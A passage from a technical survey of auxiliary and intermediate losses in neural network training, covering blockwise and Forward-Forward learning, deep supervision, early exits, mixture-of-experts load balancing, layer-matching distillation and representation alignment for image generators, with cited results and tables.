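Neither x1 nor x2 alone carries any information about the label, so the best linear classifier on the pair gives both zero weight and always predicts a probability of 50%. A straight line can separate three of the four combinations correctly, but every such line has a higher cross-entropy than the constant guess, so training does not converge to one. Using x3 therefore gives a lower local loss. Without both x1 and x2, no later layer can compute the XOR, so the network can't exceed 70% accuracy.

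An auxiliary classifier with a hidden layer would fix this, because it could compute the XOR itself and its loss would then favour x1 and x2. Rewarding the layer for preserving its input would not fix it if the layer could pass on only two of the three bits, because any two carry the same amount of information about the input. If the layer had room for all three, this reward would make it pass on x1 and x2 as well, whereas adding them would not lower the linear classifier's loss.

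Wang and colleagues used both remedies. Their loss, called InfoPro, starts from

α[−I(h, x) + β I(h, r)]

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, h is the block's output, x is the image, and r is whatever in the image has nothing to do with the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. Minimising it preserves the image in general while removing the irrelevant part. Nobody can compute I(h, r) directly, but they proved that it is at most I(h, x) − I(h, y), where y is the label. Substituting this bound gives

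−α(1 − β) I(h, x) − αβ I(h, y)

A small decoder estimates the first term from its reconstruction error, and a small classifier with hidden layers estimates the second, so each block minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and a classification loss. A variant replaces the classification loss with a contrastive loss that draws images of the same category together. The table gives the errors for ResNet-32, which has an error of 7.37% when trained end to end.

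| Blocks | Linear classifier | Deeper classifier | Deeper classifier and reconstruction | Contrastive loss and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30% | 8.69% | 8.13% | 7.76% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 11.48% | 8.64% | 8.58% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 14.17% | 11.40% | 11.13% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 16.21% | 14.23% | 12.75% |

Cutting the network into sixteen blocks lost 17.2 points, and the full method recovered 11.8 of them. The deeper classifier accounted for 8.4 of the recovered points and reconstruction for 2.0. Reconstruction mattered relatively more with four blocks. Wang and colleagues also found that early blocks did better with a small weight on the label and later blocks with a larger one.

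With only two blocks, InfoPro matched end-to-end training on ImageNet. ResNet-101 had an error of 21.85%, against 22.03% end to end, and used 39% less memory. Gradient checkpointing also saves memory, by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, and it produces the same network as ordinary end-to-end training. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it cut memory by 58% but needed about a third more computation. InfoPro with four blocks cut memory by 63% with about 6% more computation, but the error rose from 6.50% to 6.93%.

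### Training blocks without labels

If labels make early blocks discard too much, a loss that does not use them should do better. Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, tested this on ImageNet by cutting a ResNet-50 into four blocks and training each with the Barlow Twins loss. This loss takes two distorted copies of each image and computes the correlation C_ij between feature i of the first copy and feature j of the second, over a batch:

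L = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

The first term makes each feature agree across the two copies. The second discourages features from duplicating one another, so that together they preserve more information about the image.

A linear classifier on the final features reached 70.48% accuracy, compared with 71.57% when the same loss was applied end to end. Supervised training of the blocks raised the early blocks' accuracy but lowered the whole network's, as expected from the XOR example. Training the blocks one after another also did worse than training them simultaneously. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that the blocks interact usefully during training even though no gradient passes between them. Their network was less robust than the end-to-end one to blurred and otherwise degraded images, partly because it was less accurate to begin with.

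Another remedy is to widen each layer. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained small convolutional networks one layer at a time with the same Barlow Twins loss and varied the layers' width. At ordinary widths, end-to-end training was clearly better on CIFAR-10. With four layers, each 32 times as wide, layerwise training finished ahead in all three runs. In the run they show in detail, the layerwise network peaked at 78.3% accuracy and stayed close to that, while the end-to-end network peaked at 77.4% and then declined to 75.4%. Much of the final lead therefore came from that decline. The end-to-end network still had the lower training loss, so the Barlow Twins loss was an imperfect proxy for accuracy even in end-to-end training.

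These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, and a layer 32 times as wide takes much more computation. Mansur and Zylberberg widened eight-layer networks by a factor of up to 16, and these nearly caught up by the end of training.

### Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm

All these methods still use backpropagation within a block and its auxiliary network. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which does not need to propagate errors backward through layers. It replaces the usual forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one with good data and one with bad (*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, 2025).

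In Hinton's supervised version, a good example is an image with its correct label written into a few of its pixels, and a bad one has a wrong label there. Each layer has a "goodness" G, such as the sum of its squared activations, and learns to make G high for good examples and low for bad ones. Its loss is

−log σ(G(x⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(x⁻))

where x⁺ is a good example, x⁻ a bad one, σ the sigmoid and θ a threshold. If θ is 2 and the goodness is 3 for the good example and 1 for the bad one, each term is about 0.31, and the loss falls further as the two values move apart. Hinton rescales the activations to a fixed length before passing them on, because the next layer could otherwise read the answer from their size alone. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness.

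The algorithm has not scaled well. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared several of its variants with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, using ResNets of 18 to 56 layers. Backpropagation reached 95% to 96% accuracy. Methods that give each layer a richer loss, such as one for classifying images into all ten categories, scored roughly five to eight points lower. The variants based on goodness reached only 31% to 42%. One reason may be that goodness specifies only whether an image and a label match, which provides much less information than a full classification.

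Wu and colleagues also separated the effect of blocking gradients from the effect of the loss. They trained a 12-layer network on goodness, letting gradients flow only within blocks, and varied the block size. Accuracy was 53.0% with twelve one-layer blocks, 76.2% with two six-layer blocks and 78.7% with a single block, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. In this network, most of the shortfall with one-layer blocks came from blocking gradients, and about seven points came from the loss.

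They offer two explanations. When all the layers update at once, each learns from inputs that keep changing, which can stop its loss from falling below a certain level. Deeper layers may also represent different inputs in nearly the same way, leaving less for later layers to distinguish. Their proof of this second effect assumes that the weights of successive layers are independent random draws, which is not true of trained networks. But the error signals they measured became more varied as the blocks got larger, which agrees with the second explanation.

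### The remaining gap in language models

In image classification, networks trained in a few blocks with a well-chosen loss now nearly match networks trained end to end. Language models are a harder test, because their loss keeps improving with scale and small differences matter. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 125 million and 400 million weights from scratch in one, two or four blocks, using the same text for each. Every block learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) through its own auxiliary network.

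With two blocks, their best version at 400 million weights had a loss 0.027 higher than end-to-end training. With four blocks, the loss was 0.062 higher. These differences correspond to about 3% and 6% higher perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences in loss are well above the variation of about 0.0025 that Moon and colleagues measured between runs.

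Wu and colleagues found a much larger gap. At 124 million weights, their model with a separate classification loss for each layer had a perplexity of 42, against 28 for backpropagation and 258 for Forward-Forward. The ratio of its perplexity to backpropagation's also grew with model size, whereas the gap Moon and colleagues found with four blocks shrank slightly. The number of separate losses probably explains much of this difference, because Wu and colleagues' larger models had more layers and therefore more losses, while Moon and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed.

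The four-block language models showed a pattern like the one Wang and colleagues had found in image networks. The first block alone predicted the next token almost as well as the whole model. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia", though they did not test directly whether the first block had discarded information. A stronger auxiliary network with a Transformer layer (the standard building block of language models) closed 22% to 41% of the gap. Training the first block to predict the next two tokens narrowed it a little more, but doing the same at later blocks made the model worse.

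Adding a contrastive loss similar to the one in Greedy InfoMax increased the gap from 0.028 to 0.154 in the smaller, two-block model. A block could satisfy this loss by encoding a token's position and which document it came from, without learning anything useful about the text to come.

With four blocks, the best 400-million-weight version cut each machine's peak memory from 29.2 to 15.8 GiB. But the auxiliary networks added 48% to the training computation, and the reported gap with end-to-end training does not account for this. An end-to-end model given the same extra computation would presumably have been even further ahead.

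## Losses at every stage of a prediction, 2016 to 2026

Intermediate losses stayed in use in networks that refine a prediction in stages. Each stage outputs a complete prediction and the next stage starts from it, so the correct answer is a natural target for every stage. GoogLeNet's side classifiers were also trained to predict the correct answer, but the rest of the network never used their predictions.

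### Poses, boxes and outlines

Human pose estimation means locating joints such as wrists and knees in a photograph. Newell, Yang and Deng (2016), in *Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation*, built a network for this from eight "hourglasses" placed end to end. Each hourglass shrinks its map of the image to 4 by 4 points, where a small filter can compare distant parts of the body, and then enlarges it to 64 by 64 to recover exact positions. It outputs a heatmap for each joint, which gives the probability that the joint is at each point. The loss adds up the errors of all eight stages:

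L = Σ_s ‖H_s − H*‖²

Here H_s is the set of heatmaps from stage s, and H* is the set of correct ones, each with a small peak at the joint's true position. A small extra layer turns the heatmaps back into features and adds them to the input of the next hourglass. Early stages sometimes marked another person's joints or confused left with right, and later stages corrected some of these mistakes.

Newell and colleagues compared a network of two hourglasses with and without the intermediate loss. The loss helped, but they show the effect only as a curve. They give figures for dividing roughly the same number of weights among more hourglasses. Accuracy on wrists, elbows, knees and ankles was 87.4% with two hourglasses, 87.8% with four and 88.1% with eight. Halfway through the same networks, it was 84.6%, 86.5% and 87.1%. Each added hourglass also adds a loss, so these figures combine the effects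 of more hourglasses and more losses.

Placing extra losses inside a single hourglass helped less than combining two hourglasses with an intermediate loss. Before the hourglass shrinks the image, its features cover too small an area to place a joint in relation to the rest of the body. After it has enlarged the image again, no later step can revise the whole pose. A stage therefore needs enough processing to produce a reasonable estimate of the pose, and enough processing must follow to refine that estimate.

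An object detector must also predict how many objects an image contains. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, whose decoder updates a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, at every layer. A small network shared by the layers turns each query into either a box with a category or "no object". The loss first pairs predictions with true objects, one to one, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. If two queries mark the same dog, only one can be paired with it, and the loss penalises the other for not predicting "no object". DETR applies this loss after every decoder layer, which the paper reports was especially helpful for predicting the right number of objects of each class.

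*Efficient DETR* (2021) gives indirect evidence of what these losses do. Cutting DETR's decoder from six layers to one lowered average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, by 10.3 points. DETR was less sensitive to the number of layers in its encoder, which has no intermediate losses. When the researchers removed the decoder's intermediate losses, the encoder and decoder behaved much more alike. The losses evidently make each decoder layer contribute more to the refinement. However, the 10.3-point drop is the effect of removing five layers, not of removing the intermediate losses from a six-layer decoder.

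Deep supervision is also common in medical image segmentation, where a network outlines structures such as cell nuclei. In *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy*, Arafat and Poudel (2025) added components to a segmentation network one at a time. Last, they added prediction heads at three intermediate stages of the decoder, and removed the heads after training. Adding the heads raised the Dice score, a measure of the overlap between predicted and true outlines, from 0.9820 to 0.9879, where 1 is a perfect match.

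This is weak evidence because the images were synthetic and the paper elsewhere reports the complete network's mean Dice score on its test images as 0.968, a discrepancy more than three times the size of the gain. The paper also reports a second overlap measure, intersection over union, of 0.9895 for the complete network. For any pair of outlines, intersection over union equals D/(2 − D), where D is the Dice score, so it cannot be higher than the Dice score. A Dice score of 0.9879 corresponds to an intersection over union of about 0.976. The reported gain of 2.45 points in intersection over union, which Arafat and Poudel interpret as a special benefit for locating nuclei, therefore probably reflects an error or a difference in how they calculated the two scores.

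### Successive protein structures in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In CASP14, the 2020 structure prediction contest, its summed score was 244.0, against 92.1 for the second-placed team, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists intermediate losses among the design features that make repeated refinement possible.

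The last part of the network, the structure module, applies the same block eight times. Each application moves and rotates every amino acid, producing a complete structure that can be compared with the true one. The main loss aligns the final predicted structure with the true one at each amino acid in turn and measures how far the atoms are from their correct positions. An auxiliary loss applies a simpler version of this measure to the structure after each application and averages the results.

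AlphaFold 2 also feeds its outputs back into the whole network as inputs, three times in normal use. During training, it stops after a random number of passes, computes the loss on the last one, and sends gradients through that pass alone. Any pass may be the last, so the network has to learn to give a good structure after each one. On average, this has the same effect as computing a loss on every pass, but it uses much less memory.

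Jumper and his co-authors tested a version of AlphaFold 2 without this recycling, and it was less accurate. None of their published ablations removes only the losses on intermediate structures, so it is unknown how much those losses contribute to the model's accuracy.

### Speech recognition with intermediate CTC

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains a network to transcribe speech using transcripts that don't mark when each letter was spoken. For each short slice of sound, the network outputs a probability for each letter and for a blank. A sequence of these symbols, one per slice, is turned into a transcript by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. With "-" as the blank, "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-tt" both become "cat". The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that reduce to the correct transcript.

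Lee and Watanabe (2021), in *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, computed this loss a second time on the activations of the middle layer:

L = 0.7 L_CTC(final layer) + 0.3 L_CTC(middle layer)

*Layer Pruning on Demand with Intermediate CTC* (2021) points out that the second loss adds almost no computation because both losses use the same output layer. Adding this loss amounts to training a second network that skips the upper half of the first. The table gives error rates on test data without and with the extra loss. These are word error rates for the two English collections, WSJ and TED-LIUM2, and character error rates for the Chinese one, AISHELL-1. The Conformer is a Transformer with added convolutions.

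| Network | WSJ | TED-LIUM2 | AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 12 layers | 16.5% → 13.6% | 14.0% → 12.3% | 6.3% → 6.2% |
| Transformer, 24 layers | 13.9% → 12.4% | 12.2% → 10.6% | 5.9% → 5.6% |
| Transformer, 48 layers | 13.8% → 12.6% | 10.9% → 10.3% | 5.7% → 5.5% |
| Conformer, 12 layers | 12.4% → 10.8% | 9.8% → 9.1% | 6.0% → 5.6% |

The error fell in every case. These networks already had residual connections and layer normalisation, so a vanishing gradient is an unlikely explanation. Lee and Watanabe's explanation is that lower layers come to depend on the layers above them when there is no intermediate loss. Stochastic depth, which skips individual layers at random during training, does little to reduce this dependence because it rarely skips all the upper layers at once. Combining stochastic depth with the intermediate loss lowered the Conformer's error on WSJ to 9.9%, which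 fits the idea that the two methods act on different parts of the network. But on TED-LIUM2, the Conformer did better with the intermediate loss alone.

Having a middle loss mattered more than its details. With 24 layers, moving the loss from the 12th layer to the 6th raised the error on WSJ from 12.4% to 12.9%, and using losses at three middle layers lowered it to 12.0%. But when Lee and Watanabe chose either the middle or the final loss at random for each update, with probabilities equal to the weights above, the 12-layer Transformer's error was 15.0% instead of 13.6%, even though the expected loss was the same. They suggest that an update on the middle loss alone can erase features that only the final layer needs.

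*A New Benchmark of Aphasia Speech Recognition and Detection Based on E-Branchformer* (2023) describes a later variant in which the middle layer's prediction also becomes part of the input to the following layers. This makes the speech recognition model similar to the hourglass design, where later stages revise an explicit earlier prediction.

### Recursive reasoning models

In 2025, deep supervision became a central part of very small networks that solve puzzles by running the same layers repeatedly. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM), which has 27 million weights and trains on about 1,000 examples per task. HRM alternates between a fast module and a slow one, a design based on the brain.

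"Deep supervision" has a slightly different meaning here. In the networks of 2014, the term meant losses on different layers during a single pass. HRM makes up to 16 passes, called segments, over the same puzzle:

(z_m, ŷ_m) = F(sg[z_{m−1}], x)

Here x is the puzzle, z_m is the hidden state after segment m, and ŷ_m is the answer at that point. The operation sg blocks the gradient, as in local training. After each segment, HRM compares ŷ_m with the correct solution, updates the weights, and starts the next segment from z_m. Unlike the blocks in local training, the segments share weights, and each receives the original puzzle again. Later segments can therefore still use information about the puzzle that an earlier segment discarded, which may be why blocking the gradient does less harm here.

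HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. In each task, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, measured 32% on hidden tasks. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that replacing the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five points. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and eight segments doubled the score. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) summarises the comparison as a rise from 19% to 39% with deep supervision, against a rise from 35.7% to 39.0% with the hierarchy.

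But each extra segment adds both another loss and more computation, so the losses alone don't explain the doubling. ARC Prize partly separated the two effects by changing the number of segments after training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Both models do the same amount of computation at test time, so most of the benefit must come from training. A plausible reason is that repeated segments train the network on its own unfinished answers as well as on fresh puzzles.

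Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps deep supervision and replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. The network updates a working state several times, then uses it to revise a separate state that holds the answer. With 7 million weights, TRM reached 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, a version with 5 million weights solved 87.4%, compared with HRM's 55.0%.

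TRM's ablations on Sudoku-Extreme show that frequent losses did not make up for a short gradient path. HRM sends the gradient through only the last two steps of each segment, while TRM sends it through a full round of seven steps. Switching TRM to the shorter path lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 56.5%, even with deep supervision still in place.

Deep supervision didn't prevent overfitting by itself either. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) gave TRM a single state with a plain update rule. This version solved over 99% of the training Sudokus but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test ones. The model they propose also has a single state, but some numbers in that state change quickly and others slowly, and the answer comes only from the slow ones. They argue that if the answer also came from the fast numbers, training could lower the loss through those alone. Their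 model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme with the same number of weights and the same computation.

Models need the intermediate losses more on some puzzles than on others. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, built a network that picks one of its two layers at random for each step. Without deep supervision, it memorised the Sudoku-Extreme training set and generalised poorly. On Maze-Hard, which requires finding the shortest path through a large maze, it solved 82.9% of the puzzles with 16 steps and no deep supervision. Running the same trained network for 24 steps raised this to 87.1%, slightly above TRM's 85.3%.

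A model trained to refine its answer may still do little refining once trained. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, decoded the answer of a public TRM model after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, and two further steps did not change it. They also found that the model solved no puzzles when they replaced each puzzle's learned identifier with a different one, so its score depends on more than the recursion.

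Some looped language models have a more specific training target for each loop. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a prompt might state that Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and ask where three passes from Ben lead. The first loop learns to output Max, the second Eve and the third Kai. These targets are similar to the hints in "Knowledge Matters" and require knowing the right steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) trains a model's loops on the written steps of a solution. When a separate decoder converted the hidden states into text, grading each step at its own loop worked better than grading every step at the last loop.

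### When an early answer harms the final one

Refinement networks use early answers to improve the final one. Early-exit networks, which *LION-DG* (2026) describes as a generalisation of deep supervision, can output an early answer and stop. Their early classifiers therefore have to work well on their own, which can conflict with the needs of later layers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues measured the conflict between early and final classifiers in their 2017 paper on MSDNet, an image classifier with several exits. They added a single early classifier to a standard residual network and trained both classifiers together. This lowered the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, and the drop was larger the closer the early classifier was to the input. They proposed that the early layers had become specialised for the nearby classifier and had lost information that later layers needed.

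The XOR example from the discussion of local training shows how the weight of the loss matters. A layer that can pass on two of three bits may choose x1 and x2, which together determine the label, or the less reliable shortcut x3. With a linear classifier at the middle layer, the first choice gives a middle loss of 0.693 and a final loss of 0. The second gives 0.611 for both. If λ is the weight of the middle loss, the first choice has the lower total as long as

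0.693λ < 0.611 + 0.611λ

which holds for λ below about 7.4. In joint training, the early classifier therefore does harm only when its gain, multiplied by λ, exceeds the loss to the final classifier. If x1 and x2 improved the final loss by only 0.05, a weight of 1 would be enough to make the shortcut preferable.

MSDNet reduces the conflict through its architecture. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so later layers can bypass features that mainly serve an early classifier. It also keeps coarse, large-scale features from the start, which early classifiers need. These changes allow all the classifiers to be given equal weight in training.

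LayerSkip, which Elhoushi and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, adapts early exits to language models. All the exits share the model's usual output layer. The weight of an exit's loss grows roughly with the square of its depth, so an exit twice as deep counts about four times as much, and the final layer gets an additional weight. Training every exit at every step lowered the accuracy of the last layer, so the researchers either turned on the exits gradually, from the deepest to the shallowest, or trained a rotating subset of them. LayerSkip also skips layers at random during training, with later layers skipped more often.

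At run time, LayerSkip's early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them, which made generation up to 2.16 times as fast. A bad draft wastes time but does not change the output. The early exits therefore don't need to match the final layer, which is a good reason to give their losses less weight.

To save computation, researchers can also apply losses to only some stages of a many-stage network at a time. *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026) trains a network whose layers successively improve an estimate of brain activity, and for each batch adds the losses of five randomly chosen intermediate layers.

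In language-model pretraining, the right target also seems to depend on depth. Moon and colleagues found that predicting two tokens ahead helped only at their first block. They suggest that broad information about upcoming text is useful only if many layers remain to process it, and that near the output the harder target competes with next-token prediction.

Another way to save computation is to train a gate that decides how much processing each token receives. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (2026) compared two kinds of gate in a language model, with and without two auxiliary losses meant to teach the gate which tokens benefit most from more processing. Removing both losses lowered the average language-modelling loss by 0.0018 for the first gate and 0.0047 for the second. The first gate improved in all three runs. These differences are small, but removing the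 auxiliary losses also saved the computation they require, cutting the measured running time by 39%.

### Load-balancing losses in mixture-of-experts models

The most widely used auxiliary loss in large language models spreads work more evenly across parts of the model, rather than scoring drafts of an answer. It is used in mixture-of-experts models, which replace some layers with many parallel networks, called experts, and use a router to send each token to only a few of them. This gives the model many more weights without a matching increase in computation. Without the loss, the router tends to favour a few experts, which then receive most of the training and become even more likely to be chosen. If the experts are on different machines, the others also have to wait for the busiest one.

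The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss. The Switch Transformer, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer introduced in 2021, uses

L_balance = α N Σ_i f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives to that expert, and α is a small weight, set to 0.01. With four equally used experts, N Σ f_i P_i is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If one expert has a share of 70% and the others 10% each, in both f and P, it is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. The gradient passes only through P_i, since f_i comes from a discrete choice, and it lowers the probabilities of overused experts the most.

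The load-balancing loss measures how evenly the model uses its hardware, not how well it predicts text. If half the tokens in a batch are computer code and one expert handles code best, balancing sends some of that code to experts that handle it less well. Raising the loss's weight, α, reduces the risk of an uneven load but interferes more with the language-modelling loss.

In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replaced the load-balancing loss with a controller. Their router adds a bias b_i to each expert's score before choosing which experts to use. After each batch, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones by the same small, fixed amount. The bias affects only the choice of experts. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes to the output, and balancing adds no gradient to training.

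In DeepSeek's comparison, a model with one billion weights had a perplexity of 9.50 with the controller and 9.56 with the balancing loss. At three billion weights, the figures were 7.92 and 7.97. The controller also spread the load more evenly. In the smaller model, the busiest expert's load was 4% above average with the controller and 72% above with the loss. DeepSeek used the controller in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but kept a balancing loss with a weight of 0.0001 to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

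## Training a network to match another network's hidden layers, 2014 to 2026

Most of the intermediate losses in the previous sections compare a hidden layer's prediction with a correct answer. Representation matching instead uses a hidden layer of another network as the target. The designer doesn't have to work out what a layer should contain, because a trained network provides an example. But that network may have learned its activations for a different task, and copying them can leave the student network without something its own task requires.

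### FitNets

Early work on compression trained a small student network on the outputs of a large teacher. Romero and colleagues wanted students that were thinner than the teacher but also deeper, and such networks were hard to train. They therefore also trained the student's middle layer to match the teacher's, using the loss ½‖u − r(v)‖² from the first section, and called this target a hint. The hint only supplied starting weights. Once the student's lower half and the conversion layer r had learned from it, they dropped it and trained the whole student on

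L = H(y, p_S) + λ H(p_T^τ, p_S^τ)

where H is the cross-entropy, y is the correct label, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities that student and teacher give to each category. The exponent τ means dividing the scores by τ before the softmax, which makes the teacher's second and third choices more visible. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, the teacher's probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. With τ at 3, the value Romero and colleagues used, they become 67%, 24% and 9%.

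On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer student with 2.5 million weights reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for its five-layer teacher with nine million weights. The same student architecture reached only 88.2% with Lee's deep supervision, but that comparison gives the hint an advantage, because the deeply supervised network was not trained on the teacher's outputs. In a more closely matched test, Romero and colleagues replaced the hint with labels in the first stage and left the second stage unchanged, and the network failed to learn. They cited the "too greedy" explanation from 2006.

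On handwritten digits, a small student had an error of 1.9% with labels alone, 0.65% with the teacher's outputs and 0.51% with the hint as well, so the outputs accounted for most of the gain. The hint mattered more as depth increased. With a fixed budget of 30 million multiplications per image, ordinary training worked for networks of up to five layers, training on the teacher's outputs for up to seven, and training with hints for up to 13. These students had neither batch normalisation nor residual connections, two techniques that soon made deep networks trainable without a teacher.

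### Distilling language models

*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) matched hidden layers to compress BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. Smaller student networks were trained to match BERT's internal layers, first on general text and then on the data for each task. The four-layer student kept 96.8% of BERT's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and was 7.5 times smaller and 9.4 times faster. A six-layer student performed about as well as BERT.

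A student with fewer layers than its teacher needs a rule for pairing them. Researchers had proposed pairing the student's layers with evenly spaced teacher layers, random ones, or learned mixtures of all of them. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether the rule matters by including pairings that make no apparent sense. They trained students with a quarter as many layers as the teacher to match its outputs and to reduce the distance between paired layers. "Forward" pairs low layers with low ones and high with high, "reverse" pairs low layers with high ones, and "all to one" pairs every student layer with the teacher's middle layer.

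The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference texts, for describing data in words (DART) and translating English into Romanian. The first figure in each cell is for students with random starting weights, and the second is for students that started with weights copied from the teacher.

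| Pairing | MNLI | DART | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 77.4 | 38.8 / 46.3 | 8.0 / 22.4 |
| Forward | 72.5 / 79.7 | 32.6 / 47.9 | 18.1 / 22.7 |
| Reverse | 69.3 / 79.2 | 33.1 / 48.5 | 17.2 / 21.6 |
| All to one | 74.0 / 79.4 | 33.9 / 47.1 | 17.2 / 21.9 |
| Random | 71.2 / 79.3 | 32.7 / 48.2 | 16.7 / 22.0 |

On MNLI, every layer pairing beat no matching, and the reversed order scored at most about three points below the forward order. On DART, however, matching lowered the scores of randomly initialised students by five or six points. Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting was the cause. In translation, when students started from copied weights, only the forward pairing beat no matching, and by just 0.3 points.

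They explain this geometrically. Suppose a student layer's activations are at (0, 0) and two teacher layers are at (3, 1) and (3, −1). The directions from the student to the two targets have a cosine of 0.8, so matching either one moves the student in a similar direction. Most of the angles they measured in their trained networks were acute. A hidden-layer target can therefore help even if it isn't the right target for that layer, so a gain from matching is weak evidence that the designer understood what the layer should compute.

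Layer choice still has some effect in other settings. *DistillLens* (2026) converts hidden states into word predictions before comparing them. Every set of layers it tried beat the baseline, but spaced-out layers did better than consecutive ones. *CompoDistill* (2025) works with models that handle both images and text. It matches their attention, the weights that determine which parts of the input a layer combines. Pairing layers in groups worked best.

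The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts an ordinary language model, which generates text from left to right, into one that fills in masked words in any order. A frozen copy of the original model receives the complete text, and the new model learns to reproduce the copy's hidden states in every layer at the masked positions.

### Representation alignment for image generators

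The best-known recent use of representation matching is in image generation, where teacher and student have different tasks. Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise. In training, the network receives a mixture

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

where z is a compressed training image, ε is random noise and t is between 0 and 1. Given z_t, t and the image's category, it learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

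Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, argued that such networks train slowly mainly because they have trouble learning good internal features of images. Their method, REPA, borrows these features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained on photographs without labels. The largest model they aligned, SiT-XL/2, has 28 blocks, and they placed the loss at the eighth:

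L = L_denoise − λ (1/N) Σ_n cos(y_n, g(h_n))

The image is divided into N patches. DINOv2 takes the clean image and outputs a vector y_n for patch n, while h_n is the generator's hidden state for the same patch of the noisy image. A small network g, the projector, converts h_n to the size of y_n. λ is 0.5, and the added term trains only the first eight blocks. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so unlike the small network in the first section, the generator cannot improve its score just by rescaling its activations. DINOv2 and the projector are no longer needed after training.

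The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass generated and real images through an Inception network, a descendant of GoogLeNet, and compare the mean and covariance of the activations in one of its late layers. Lower scores are better. FID therefore also uses a hidden layer, but only to check the generator.

With REPA, SiT-XL/2 reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps, better than the 8.3 it reached without REPA after seven million. With classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the category, the final FID was 1.42 with REPA and 2.06 without it.

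The same paper has an early example of better features coming with worse images. When Yu and colleagues moved the loss to a deeper block, the accuracy of a linear probe classifying images from the generator's hidden states rose from 68.1% to 71.1%, but FID worsened from 10.0 to 12.1. A likely reason is that moving the loss deeper leaves fewer blocks free to turn the features into an image.

### When alignment starts to hinder

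Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, found that removing the loss after 100,000 steps made the images worse than keeping it, but removing it after 400,000 steps made them better.

To see why, they computed the gradients of the denoising loss and the REPA loss at block 8 and measured the cosine between them. The cosine is positive when a step that lowers one loss also tends to lower the other, and negative when the losses conflict. At a noise level of t = 0.1, it was 0.07 after 100,000 steps, 0.01 after 400,000 and −0.49 after four million.

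They describe this as agreement, then independence, then conflict, but the measurements fit those stages only loosely. Even the early agreement was slight, since a cosine of 0.07 is an angle of 86 degrees. Between 300,000 and 600,000 steps, the values at low noise were sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The conflict is clear only at four million steps, long after the point where they recommend stopping.

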